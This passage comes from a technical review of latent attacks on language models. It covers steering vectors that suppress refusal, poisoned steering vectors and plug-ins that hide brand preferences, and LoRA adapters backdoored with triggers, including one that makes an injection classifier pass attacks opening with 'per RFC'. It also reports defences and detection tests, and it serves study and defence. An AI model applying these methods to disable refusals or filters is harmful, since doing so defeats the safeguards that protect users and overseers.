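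People who run open-weight models have direct access to the activations, adapters and caches, while customers of a hosted service can reach little beyond text and perhaps a shared cache. The hosted model's activations and caches are within reach of the provider's staff and suppliers, and of anyone who breaks in. If the hosted model is open-weight, an attacker can study an identical copy to learn how it responds to an altered state, but still needs some way to alter the provider's copy.

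### Why not just retrain the model?

One objection is that latent task injection gives attackers almost nothing new, because anyone who can write to a model's activations probably also has its weights and can retrain it to do whatever they want.

Someone acting alone on their own machine can already fine-tune an open-weight model to stop refusing requests, and can delete any input filter. Steering may take less compute and be easier to undo, but it lets them do little that they couldn't do before. Results showing that people can steer their own models towards harmful answers are therefore weak evidence of a new danger to anyone who relies on prompt-level safeguards, because the people doing the steering could already bypass those safeguards.

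The objection assumes that the attacker and the victim use the same copy of the model. Retraining a model at home changes nothing on anyone else's computer. An adapter can deliver that retraining to other people, so in this case the two methods are the same attack. The attacker could publish a complete retrained model instead, but an adapter is much smaller and works with a base model that the victim already has and trusts. Checking the base model's files wouldn't reveal the problem. If the attacker published the adapter, comparing it with its published checksum, a short code for confirming that a file is unaltered, wouldn't reveal the problem either.

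A tenant on a shared server can't access the weights, so they can't retrain the model. Their attack depends entirely on what the server shares between customers.

An insider with complete control of a server could replace the weights or edit the model's answers, so they would choose a latent attack mainly for concealment. The same can be true of someone with less access. vLLM's developers warn that anyone who can write to the engine's cache directories, which hold compiled code and downloaded files rather than the KV cache, may be able to run any program they like.

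Other insiders have less access. The attacker in Ganesh and colleagues' study can read and write cached states but can't change the weights or the prompt. Wang and colleagues let their attacker alter intermediate states but not the prompts, the weights or the final answer. Both groups gave themselves this access on models they ran, so their results show only what such an attacker could do. How often one exists depends on how operators divide up their systems. For instance, a company that pays another firm to store its cached states gives that firm a chance to alter them without handing over the weights.

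## Can activation steering switch off refusal?

In the open-weight chat models that researchers have tested, someone who can write to the activations can usually stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Researchers have studied refusal closely, partly because they can measure it by counting how often a model complies with requests it should decline. Attackers gain little by steering their own copy of a model, since they could also retrain it, but steering a model that other people use changes the answers those people get without changing their prompts. An operator can also weaken refusal by accident while steering for something harmless.

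### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's average activations on harmful instructions with its averages on harmless ones. For every model, they found one difference between these averages that could switch refusal on or off, which they called the *refusal direction*.

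When the researchers removed this direction from the residual stream, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. When they added it while the models processed harmless instructions, the models refused those too. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Together, the two tests show that the direction causally affects refusal.

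The researchers also showed that a permanent edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as removing the direction during a run. In the largest model of each family, this edit changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse. These changes are small enough that someone using an edited model for ordinary work probably wouldn't notice them.

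The system message could still make a large difference. On a separate set of harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 80% of the time without its default system message and 23% of the time with it. For the 70B version, the figures were 63% and 4%. The Llama 2 message contains explicit safety guidelines, although further tests suggested that its wording doesn't fully explain the difference. In Qwen 7B, the default message gave no protection. People running their own copy of a model can delete the message, but an intruder who can only alter activations on someone else's server can't. A safeguard written as text may therefore sometimes limit a latent attack.

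Hostile text can also suppress the refusal direction. In the smallest Qwen model, a string that defeats refusal suppressed the direction until harmful and harmless requests produced similar values along it. The researchers examined only one model and one string. They also caution that their results may not extend to larger proprietary models, and that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

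### Several components of refusal

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, published in 2025, found that refusal has more structure than earlier work had described, with *cones* of directions in versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.

A cone is the set of all directions made by combining a few basic directions in non-negative amounts. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested, and directions sampled from anywhere in a cone controlled refusal. Finding one direction that works therefore doesn't show that it is the only one.

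Models also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal from three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds included refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of requests that assume the model has a body. The researchers compared the directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for those pointing opposite ways. Typical values in Gemma 2 were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0.

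Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. The direction for incomplete questions, for example, produced short expressions of confusion, while others produced moral objections or professional disclaimers.

After Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction, the models still refused about 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. In Gemma 2, removing a direction from any one category cancelled at most 14% of refusals in a mixed test, while removing a direction drawn from all 11 categories cancelled 81%. They conclude that refusals share a common core, with additional features for particular subjects and styles.

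Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reached a similar view by comparing refusals of unsafe requests with refusals to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. They used 213 sets of closely matched prompts to reduce the effect of differences in topic and wording. At the layer where the two refusal directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was 0.70–0.79 across six models. Features specific to one type of refusal became more prominent in later layers. They suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then determines the reason.

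The 2024 result is therefore better evidence that one direction can control refusal than that it fully explains refusal. One direction can have a large effect because it overlaps with a shared core, and Arditi and colleagues tested it only on refusals for safety reasons. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) also reports that training on more varied refusals can make removal attacks less effective.

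Recognising harm may also be separate from refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harm and refusal, and a model could still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal. A defender who monitors activations might then still be able to detect that representation of harm.

### Steering as a deliberate attack

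*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2023) was an early paper describing steering as a security threat. In its scenario, an attacker downloads an open-weight model, adds hostile steering vectors and offers the modified model to others through a web service or a model-sharing site. The vectors act on whatever users type, so the attacker doesn't need to alter their prompts or hide the changes.

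Wang and Shu tried to make two models less truthful, more toxic, more biased and more willing to fulfil harmful requests, and reported that the attack was highly effective. They assumed that their attacker couldn't afford fine-tuning. Cost is a weaker reason to choose steering now that people can train small adapters or edit out the refusal direction. Steering still has the advantage of being hidden from users, but it matters more for an insider who can reach little besides the activations, or for an outsider who supplies the operator with a poisoned vector, as *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes.

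The four targets also differ in whom they harm. Reduced truthfulness can mislead someone who asks an ordinary question. Weakened refusal mostly helps a person who was already making a harmful request, and has little effect on someone who only wants a summary of a CV. In both cases the attack changes how the model tends to respond, but the user's prompt still sets the task.

### Safety lost by accident

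An operator may steer a model without meaning to affect its safety. In the March 2026 audit by Li and colleagues, steering changed attack success by anywhere from −50 to +57 percentage points. The audit covered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set.

The largest changes came when the requests also contained simple jailbreak wording. Without it, steering usually moved the rate by less than 15 percentage points. One exception was Qwen2.5 14B, where steering towards self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak and to 80% with one. In most cases, then, steering weakened refusal but much of the change depended on the jailbreak wording, so an input filter that recognised that wording could still have blocked those requests.

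A trait's name was a poor predictor of how steering towards it affected safety. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made the models less safe, which seems natural for traits that involve going along with people. But steering towards coordinating with other AIs, which sounds more worrying, made them safer. In most of the models, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction predicted the effect. Vectors that pointed partly against refusal raised the attack success rate, while those that pointed partly along it lowered the rate but could also make a model refuse harmless requests.

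In five of the models, the correlation between this similarity and the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95. In the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B, it was only 0.15. Steering changed that model's attack success by an average of just 1.4 points in this test, so there was little variation to explain. That can't be the whole reason, because Llama 2 7B's attack success changed by just 2.8 points and the correlation was still strong. Some caution about these correlations is warranted because each steering vector provides only one data point per model, and Li and colleagues chose the jailbreak wording that showed the clearest effect.

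To test whether the overlap caused the damage, the researchers removed it from each steering vector before using the vector:

$$v_{\perp} = v - (v \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. Suppose $\hat{r} = (0, 1)$ and the steering vector is $v = (2, -1)$, which points partly against refusal. The formula gives $v_{\perp} = (2, 0)$, which has no component along $\hat{r}$.

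This helped only a little. The average change in attack success shrank by about 15–25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. For Qwen2.5 14B with one type of jailbreak wording, the change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. The overlap therefore caused some of the damage, but most of it remains unexplained.

Li and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that refusal depends on more than one direction. In the toy example, suppose that $\hat{s} = (-0.8, 0.6)$ also promotes refusal. The original vector pushes against it with strength 2.2, and the corrected vector still pushes against it with strength 1.6. The second reason is that later layers transform whatever the vector adds, and may recreate an effect on refusal that the correction removed.

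*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, gives some support to the first explanation. They used optimisation to find a different component to remove from the steering vectors. Removing it brought average attack success close to or below the unsteered level in three models, so much of the damage evidently came from parts of the vectors outside the standard refusal direction. The result doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the optimisation scored each component by the model's output and so could also have accounted for what later layers do.

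### Steering for compliance and JSON

Operators of commercial chatbots are more likely to steer for fewer needless refusals, or for answers in JSON, a text format that other programs can read, than for self-awareness. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested the first two uses on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The operator controlled the steering and made the vectors from harmless data. The attacker could only send text and read the answers, like a customer of a hosted model.

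Both kinds of steering worked as intended. Gemma's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of Llama 2's answers in valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%. But steering also made the models less safe, as measured on 400 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. Compliance steering raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 from 2% to 38.5%. Llama 3 had refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering, so the operator would have gained very little.

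The compliance vector came from contrasting compliant answers with refusals, so its result is not very surprising. But steering for JSON formatting, which has no obvious connection to safety, raised Llama 2's attack success rate from 0% to 11.5%.

An automated method that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies succeeded 77% of the time against Llama 2 without steering. Compliance steering raised this to 95% and JSON steering to 89%. Steering also raised success rates in tests of two other methods, but these used only 50 requests. JSON steering's smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, was two more successes.

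Xiong and colleagues attribute the damage partly to the first few words of an answer. A model often refuses at the start, but if it begins with agreement or an opening bracket, it tends to continue that way. Their measurements fit this explanation, since steering changed the probabilities of the first few tokens much more than those of later ones.

They also argue that steering makes the model represent harmful requests more like harmless ones. On a two-dimensional map of Llama 3's activations, about 60% of the steered harmful requests moved into the region of harmless ones. This is weaker evidence because such maps distort distances. The argument also seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can continue to represent harm after a jailbreak stops it from refusing, though the two groups studied different interventions. Whether a monitor could still detect the harmful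 request may depend on the kind of steering.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that benign steering might also weaken a model's ranking of instructions by source, which protects against commands hidden in documents, but they didn't test this. If steering does have this effect, a vector an operator adds to control formatting could make ordinary prompt injection easier, even for an attacker with no access to the activations.

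Checking that steering works and leaves other abilities intact may not reveal that it has weakened safety behaviour. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied steering intended to reduce needless refusals. It did reduce them, and it largely preserved fluency, unrelated abilities and closely related behaviour, but safety behaviour weakened when the kinds of prompts changed. Xiong and colleagues advise operators to run safety tests on the steered model itself and repeat them whenever the vector or its strength changes.

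One benchmark may not be enough to measure how steering affects safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which developers add a vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, so that training builds less of the trait into the weights. When they used it against sycophancy in Qwen2.5 14B, safety did not change on one benchmark and improved slightly on another, but on a third the model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%.

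The method used against hallucination also cut attack success by 39 to 85 points in three models. However, fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened refusal, so the vector may mainly have prevented that damage. Each setting had only one run, so the small differences could be noise.

### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour after a narrow change to a model. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector could transfer this change to a model without that fine-tuning.

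They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, measured how its activations differed from the original's on the same prompts, and added the average difference to the original model's activations. The table shows how often each version gave an answer that was both harmful and coherent on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
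|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2% | 22% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 1% | 20% |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in all six models, but this doesn't mean that steering is inherently more dangerous, because the researchers had amplified the steering vector (the difference between the two versions). At its original size, the vector had almost no effect on Qwen3.5 27B. With too much amplification, the model produced mostly nonsense, so its harmful-answer rate fell to zero.

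The source of the vector also mattered. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips likewise made Qwen3.5 27B less safe, while vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect. However, Cao and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2025) weakened refusal even with random vectors. The studies used different models and methods, so it is unclear how much of the damage requires a harmful source and how much can come from any disturbance to the activations.

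The study's benchmarks also may not have measured emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues note that it differs from an ordinary jailbreak, since a misaligned model may still refuse direct requests for harm while behaving badly in open-ended conversations. But StrongREJECT and the study's other benchmark consist of harmful requests, so high scores could come largely from weakened refusal rather than a wider change in the model's character.

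The most useful finding for an attacker is that a vector can transfer some effects of harmful training to a model without changing its weights. An operator could cause the same effects by accident by taking a vector from a model trained on bad data. But both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the results show only that the steered models were more willing to give harmful answers when asked. They don't show whether the vector from insecure code would make a model insert vulnerabilities into a user's program or pursue any other goal chosen in advance.

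## Can a shared steering vector carry a hidden effect?

Operators had usually made the vectors that weakened refusal by accident. But people also download vectors made by strangers, and a publisher can build in an effect that the description omits. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (June 2026) describes vectors that control language or formatting but also covertly weaken refusal. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid a brand preference in a plug-in that also made models refuse harmful requests more often.

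### What people share

To make a steering vector, developers often write pairs of texts that differ in one respect. For a vector that makes a model answer in Spanish, one text in each pair might contain a question and an instruction to answer in Spanish, and the other only the question. The developer runs the model on all the texts and subtracts one average activation from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^{-})$$

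Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $x_i^{+}$ and $x_i^{-}$ are the texts with and without the instruction, and $h(x)$ is the model's activation for a text at a chosen layer. Any other consistent difference between the two groups of texts also ends up in $v$.

According to *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, people already share vectors and text pairs. In llama.cpp, a user can apply a downloaded vector with a single launch option. Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for open-weight models such as Llama 3 and Mistral Large, and free Python libraries can import them. This kind of sharing is still much less common than sharing whole models.

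A publisher may release a vector with the text pairs used to compute it and a recommended strength. Someone who distrusts the vector can then recompute it from the pairs, but still has to trust whoever wrote them.

### Two effects in one vector

Xiong and colleagues offer a simplified picture of how steering can affect refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever a score, $w \cdot h$, passes some threshold, where $h$ is the activation and $w$ is the direction that the model uses to recognise harmful requests. Steering changes the score to

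$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

If $v$ is at right angles to $w$, the last term is zero and refusal doesn't change. Otherwise, steering shifts the score by the same amount on every prompt. Training doesn't guarantee that the direction for a useful feature, such as Spanish, will be at right angles to $w$.

For example, suppose the first coordinate tracks Spanish, the second tracks harm, and the model refuses when the second is above 1. A harmless question gives $(0, 0.2)$ and a harmful one gives $(0, 2)$. Adding a benign vector, $(3, 0)$, produces Spanish without changing which question the model refuses. Adding $(3, -1.5)$ also produces Spanish, but the harmful question now gives $(3, 0.5)$, so the model answers it. The model still answers the harmless question, which now gives $(3, -1.3)$. Someone who tested both vectors only on harmless questions would see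 no difference.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that in real models, even directions at right angles can affect each other, because later layers don't process them in a purely linear way.

Steering can also affect behaviours other than refusal. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used five steering methods on three models to suppress refusal or to reduce hallucination or bias, then tested the models on many other behaviours. Social behaviours, which include flattery and favouring particular brands, were the most vulnerable and worsened by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted one model's political views to the right and another's to the left. Reasoning hardly changed, so a reasoning test may reveal little about a downloaded vector's side effects. The researchers hypothesise that models pack many concepts into too few dimensions,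 which would make directions overlap.

### Poisoned example texts

A publisher can create such a side effect on purpose by tampering with the example texts. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with vectors for answering in Spanish, in French, in lower case or with bold text. Small changes to the texts' wording made each of the eight vectors also push against refusal.

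They then compared each poisoned vector with a clean one at the same strength, using 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. The attack success rate was 20–55% with the poisoned vectors, and below 11% with the clean vectors in seven of the eight cases. The lower-case vector for Llama produced the largest increase, from 4% to 55%, but results for that vector varied considerably between three repetitions of the attack.

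The clean vector for lower case on Gemma was the exception, with an attack success rate of 25%. It produced lower case in only 14% of answers to harmless prompts, so a careful user would probably have rejected it.

The poisoned vectors produced the advertised feature about as often as the clean ones. In six cases, the share of harmless answers with the feature was within 7 percentage points of the clean vector's, and in the other two it was 8 and 11 points higher. Seven of the eight poisoned vectors were also about as long as their clean counterparts, so greater length doesn't explain the loss of refusal. The vectors did differ in direction. The clean ones were almost at right angles to the refusal direction, whereas the poisoned ones pointed partly against it, with a cosine similarity of 0.22–0.59 to its opposite.

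These rates assume that users accept the publisher's recommended strength, which the researchers chose to favour the attack while keeping the vector plausible. The hidden effect might be weaker at another strength, but it could be stronger in larger models. Li and colleagues found that in the Qwen2.5 family, the same overlap with the refusal direction went with a bigger change in attack success as models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Nobody has tried the poisoned texts on a model above 8 billion parameters.

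A publisher can even supply a certificate that the vector comes from the published texts. A user who repeats the calculation will get exactly the same vector, but this confirms only that the publisher did the subtraction correctly. The tampering is in the texts, so every correct calculation reproduces its effect.

Reading the texts is unlikely to help either, because most of the changes look like ordinary rephrasing. When the researchers asked an AI model to screen the texts for harm or tampering, it missed nearly all of them.

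A user can avoid the problem by writing new text pairs and making their own vector from them. This is much less work than training a model, since each vector in the study came from only 20 pairs. The researchers recommend testing shared vectors on harmful requests as well as on the prompts they are meant for. An input filter could still catch these attacks, because the harmful request appears openly in the prompt.

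### Removing the hidden component

The researchers also tested a countermeasure that subtracts the vector's component along the refusal direction, the same correction that Li and colleagues had tried on ordinary vectors. They measured how much of the gap between poisoned and clean vectors it closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{poisoned}} - A_{\text{corrected}}}{A_{\text{poisoned}} - A_{\text{clean}}}$$

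where $A$ is the attack success rate. The average was about 82%. If a poisoned vector had a rate of 50% and the clean one 5%, recovering 82% of the gap would bring the rate down to about 13%. The advertised effect changed by at most 9 points, and the correction made little difference to clean vectors, so a cautious user could apply it to every download.

Another option is to reject any vector that points too strongly against refusal. When the researchers restricted the attack to vectors that would pass such a check, using the lower-case vector for Llama, the attack regained at most 9% of its original effect.

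The correction is much less useful against accidental damage. Li and Kasneci tried it on unpoisoned vectors and compared it with removing a direction they found by optimisation. The table shows average attack success rates across three steered traits and seven kinds of attack.

| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
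| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction recovered only about 13%, 45% and 15% of the gap in the three models, measured against the unsteered model. It makes sense that these figures are lower than 82%, because the poisoned texts had turned the vectors against the refusal direction. Most of the damage from ordinary vectors lies outside that direction, so removing it is at best a partial defence.

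The learned direction did better and largely preserved the intended steering, but it increased needless refusals on borderline questions by up to about 4 points. Li and Kasneci didn't test the direction on poisoned vectors.

Honest publishers can also reduce accidental damage when they make a vector. In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues included harmful prompts in the data for a compliance vector, and the steered model resisted attacks better than one steered with the usual compliance vector. This can't protect users if the publisher is the attacker.

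### Weaknesses in steering libraries

Users have to make these checks themselves because the software that loads the vectors checks very little. Yan and colleagues audited eight open-source steering libraries, including llama.cpp's steering function, IBM's activation-steering and the vLLM-Lens plug-in, and found the same three weaknesses in all eight.

None of the libraries checks a component's integrity with a digital signature or a hash. If an intruder replaced a vector on a sharing site, the library would load the replacement without a warning. An integrity check would detect that substitution, but it wouldn't detect the poisoned texts, because in that case the attacker publishes the file and nobody alters it afterward.

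The libraries also give components more access than they need. A component can read and change the residual stream at any layer, and no library limits the size of the change. Steering requires some access to the residual stream, but a library could restrict a component to one layer or cap the size of its change. All the libraries except llama.cpp also give components access to files.

In four libraries, loading a component can run code hidden inside it. Yan and colleagues attribute this to pickle, a Python file format that can hold instructions as well as data, although their table lists other formats for one of the four. This is a more basic danger than a bad vector, because the code could attack the computer without changing the model's activations. llama.cpp avoids it by loading plain numbers.

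The third weakness is that none of the libraries monitors the residual stream for unusual changes while the model runs, so an operator would have to notice a hidden effect from the model's answers.

### A hidden brand preference

Yan and colleagues then built a malicious plug-in that strengthens refusal, as advertised, but also makes the model favour a chosen brand. They tested it on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and six brands of soft drinks, sportswear and cars. They counted the attack as successful when the model named the chosen brand in answer to a neutral consumer question.

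The headline result is a success rate of 97.8%, for Coca-Cola on Llama 3.1 8B. Without the plug-in, the model named Coca-Cola in 26.7% of answers, so the increase was 71 points. On the same model, Nike rose from 48.9% to 100%. The smallest increase was for Adidas on Qwen2.5 14B, from 53.3% to 71.1%. The percentages are consistent with only 45 questions per brand, in which case one answer moves the rate by more than 2 points. Most of the increases are still far too large to be noise.

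With the malicious plug-in, the models refused 96–100% of harmful requests, the same as with a benign version. Mistral 7B had refused only 16% without a plug-in. A user who tested the plug-in on harmful requests, as the case of the poisoned vectors suggests doing, would therefore have thought it excellent. To find the hidden preference, the user would have to ask about shopping and compare the answers with those of the unsteered model.

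The plug-in is more than a fixed vector, because its effect depends on the kind of request. When Yan and colleagues added a brand component to a refusal component, the brand still appeared in 73–80% of answers, but the model refused only 56–68% of harmful requests, which a user testing refusal might have noticed. The near-perfect combination is therefore evidence about plug-ins that adapt to the request, and a fixed vector may not match it.

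This attack comes closer to implanting a chosen task than weakening refusal does. The attacker picks the brand in advance, and the victim asks an innocent question, so an input filter has no harmful request to detect. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which interventions on a model's activations approximated the effect of an instruction in the prompt, and "mention this brand" is a simple instruction. Naming a brand is a weak test of success because a model can mention Coca-Cola while recommending something else. Measuring tone partly addresses this problem. Among the Llama 3.1 8B answers that named Coca-Cola, the share with a positive tone rose from 42% to 96%.

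Yan and colleagues also propose a defence, Scrubbing, that suppresses unusual changes to the activations while the model runs. They state that it reduces the attack success rate by 80%, but they report no experiment to support this and don't show whether legitimate steering still works. The figure is also hard to interpret, because cutting a 97.8% success rate by 80% would leave about 20%, which is lower than the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B named Coca-Cola with no plug-in. The 80% isn't comparable with the 82% for poisoned vectors, which measures how far the rate fell towards a clean vector's rate, not towards zero.

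## Can a downloaded adapter carry a hidden task?

An adapter can carry at least a simple hidden task. Researchers have trained adapters that do their advertised job but also make the model name a chosen brand, mislabel an attack or stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger appears. Yan and colleagues needed a plug-in that adjusted to each request to hide a brand preference behind good refusal scores, but an adapter can do something similar with its weights alone.

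### Why adapters are hard to inspect

People share adapters because they are small. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, report that an adapter for Llama 2 7B is about 10 MB, while the full model is 14 GB. Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters, and Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, notes that users often deploy one after little more than a quick check. An adapter file holds matrices of numbers and usually comes without its training data, so a reviewer can't look through it for suspicious lines as they could with a program's source code. A digital signature would confirm who published the adapter, but wouldn't show what it does.

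Unlike a typical steering vector, an adapter is learned through training, and its effect becomes permanent once someone adds it to the model's weights. It can also respond to a trigger. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the second is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Let the adapter be

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

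For an ordinary input, $x = (2, 0)$, the adapter's contribution $BAx$ is $(0, 0)$, so the output doesn't change. When the trigger is present, $x = (2, 1)$ and the contribution is $(3, 0)$. A steering vector of $(3, 0)$ would have changed both results. Real adapters are never this simple, but the example shows how a test without the trigger can miss a backdoor.

Liu and colleagues hid backdoors in two adapters for Llama 2 7B, one for programming and one for mathematics. One of the backdoors inserted "Amazon" into answers to questions about OpenAI. The word appeared in 85% of answers with the backdoored programming adapter and 92.5% with the backdoored mathematics adapter, compared with none with a clean programming adapter. Someone who judged the backdoored programming adapter by its programming would have had no reason to reject it. It scored 19.4% on a programming test, compared with 19.8%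 for the clean adapter and 17.4% for the model without an adapter.

### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Lelle's study, published in May 2026, measured how many training examples an attacker would have to poison to plant a backdoor in an adapter. The adapter turned Qwen2.5 1.5B into a classifier that labels prompts as injections or benign. The backdoor made it label an injection as benign if the prompt opened with a particular citation beginning "per RFC" (RFCs are documents that define internet standards). A developer might well install such a classifier as an input filter, in which case the latent attack would disable a prompt-level safeguard.

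The table shows how often the trigger got a test injection past the classifier. The clean training set had 546 examples. Figures are averages of three training runs unless marked otherwise.

| Poisoned examples added | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% (one run) | 26% |
| 10 | 2% (one run) | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% (one run) |
| 25 | 100% (one run) | 100% (one run) |

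The smaller model passed 90% with 23 poisoned examples, about 4% of its training set. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 94–97% regardless of how many poisoned examples Lelle added. The larger model needed fewer to pass 90%, so its size gave no protection.

Results varied most where the backdoor was only partly reliable. With 22 poisoned examples, the smaller model's average was 69%, lower than with 21, and the standard deviation between runs was 22 percentage points. Lelle attributes this to which examples were poisoned. But each run also changed the adapter's random starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate these causes. In Llama 3.2 1B, 25 poisoned examples gave an average of 71%, but one of the three runs reached only about 30%.

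The attack also worked less often with a smaller adapter. When Lelle halved the width of the thin matrices in the Qwen2.5 1.5B adapter, the attack succeeded only 53% of the time with 25 poisoned examples, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. This doesn't much help someone downloading an adapter, because the publisher chooses the width.

### How far the behaviour spread beyond the trigger

The backdoors responded to more than the exact phrase from training. In Qwen2.5 1.5B with 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, but citations of other technical standards with the same structure triggered it only 17% of the time. The model had apparently learned to react to "RFC" and not to technical citations in general.

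Llama 3.2 1B learned a different part of the same trigger phrase. In the two runs where it learned the backdoor, openings that began with the letters "per" worked 84–90% of the time, and other openings 6–10%. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" got injections past the classifier. Lelle can't yet explain why the two models differed. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a backdoor trained with a longer trigger, made mostly of common words, generalized only to close variants of that trigger.

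A broad trigger gives an attacker more ways to set off the backdoor, but other people are also more likely to set it off by accident. A filter that passed nearly every injection beginning with "per" would eventually look faulty to the people using it.

A trigger can also be a whole topic. For their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the training data to teach models to add a chosen snippet of code to answers about Python. The models added it to 64–72% of those answers and to at most 1.5% of answers on comparable topics. The training updated all the models' weights, so the result doesn't show that an adapter would work as well.

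### What behavioural tests caught

Checking the classifier's accuracy on ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal the backdoor. Lelle instead placed about 20 different openings in front of known injections and recorded $r_p$, the share that the classifier labelled benign with opening $p$. One warning sign is a high average across the openings, $\bar{r}$. Another is a large gap between the most effective opening and the average:

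$$\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \bar{r}$$

If one opening in 20 always works and the others never do, the average success rate is 5%, which is 95 points below the best opening's rate. If many openings work, the average is high.

Lelle ran the test on four clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones for Qwen2.5 1.5B. When the openings included other RFC citations but not the trigger, each measure detected all 30 poisoned adapters. When the openings included no RFC citations, the gap detected 25 and the average detected 26. The missed adapters had all been trained on 15–19 poisoned examples, so their backdoors were unreliable. The same thresholds correctly classified all 11 adapters that Lelle tested on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 1B.

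None of the four clean adapters caused a false alarm, but Lelle had set the thresholds so that none would. The test did much worse on adapters with the longer trigger when none of the openings resembled that trigger. In that case, the gap did not separate poisoned adapters from clean ones, and the average clearly flagged only two of the three poisoned adapters.

The search was also easier because there were only two labels, and the tester knew that "benign" was the wrong one for an injection. With a chatbot adapter, the tester would have to guess both the trigger and the hidden behaviour. Someone testing Liu and colleagues' programming adapter could try thousands of unusual phrases without thinking to ask about OpenAI and count how often the answers mention Amazon.

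### Merging as a route of spread

People combine adapters to get several abilities at once. In the simplest case, this means adding both changes to the base weights:

$$W' = W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

If one of the adapters has a backdoor, its changes go into the combined model along with the rest.

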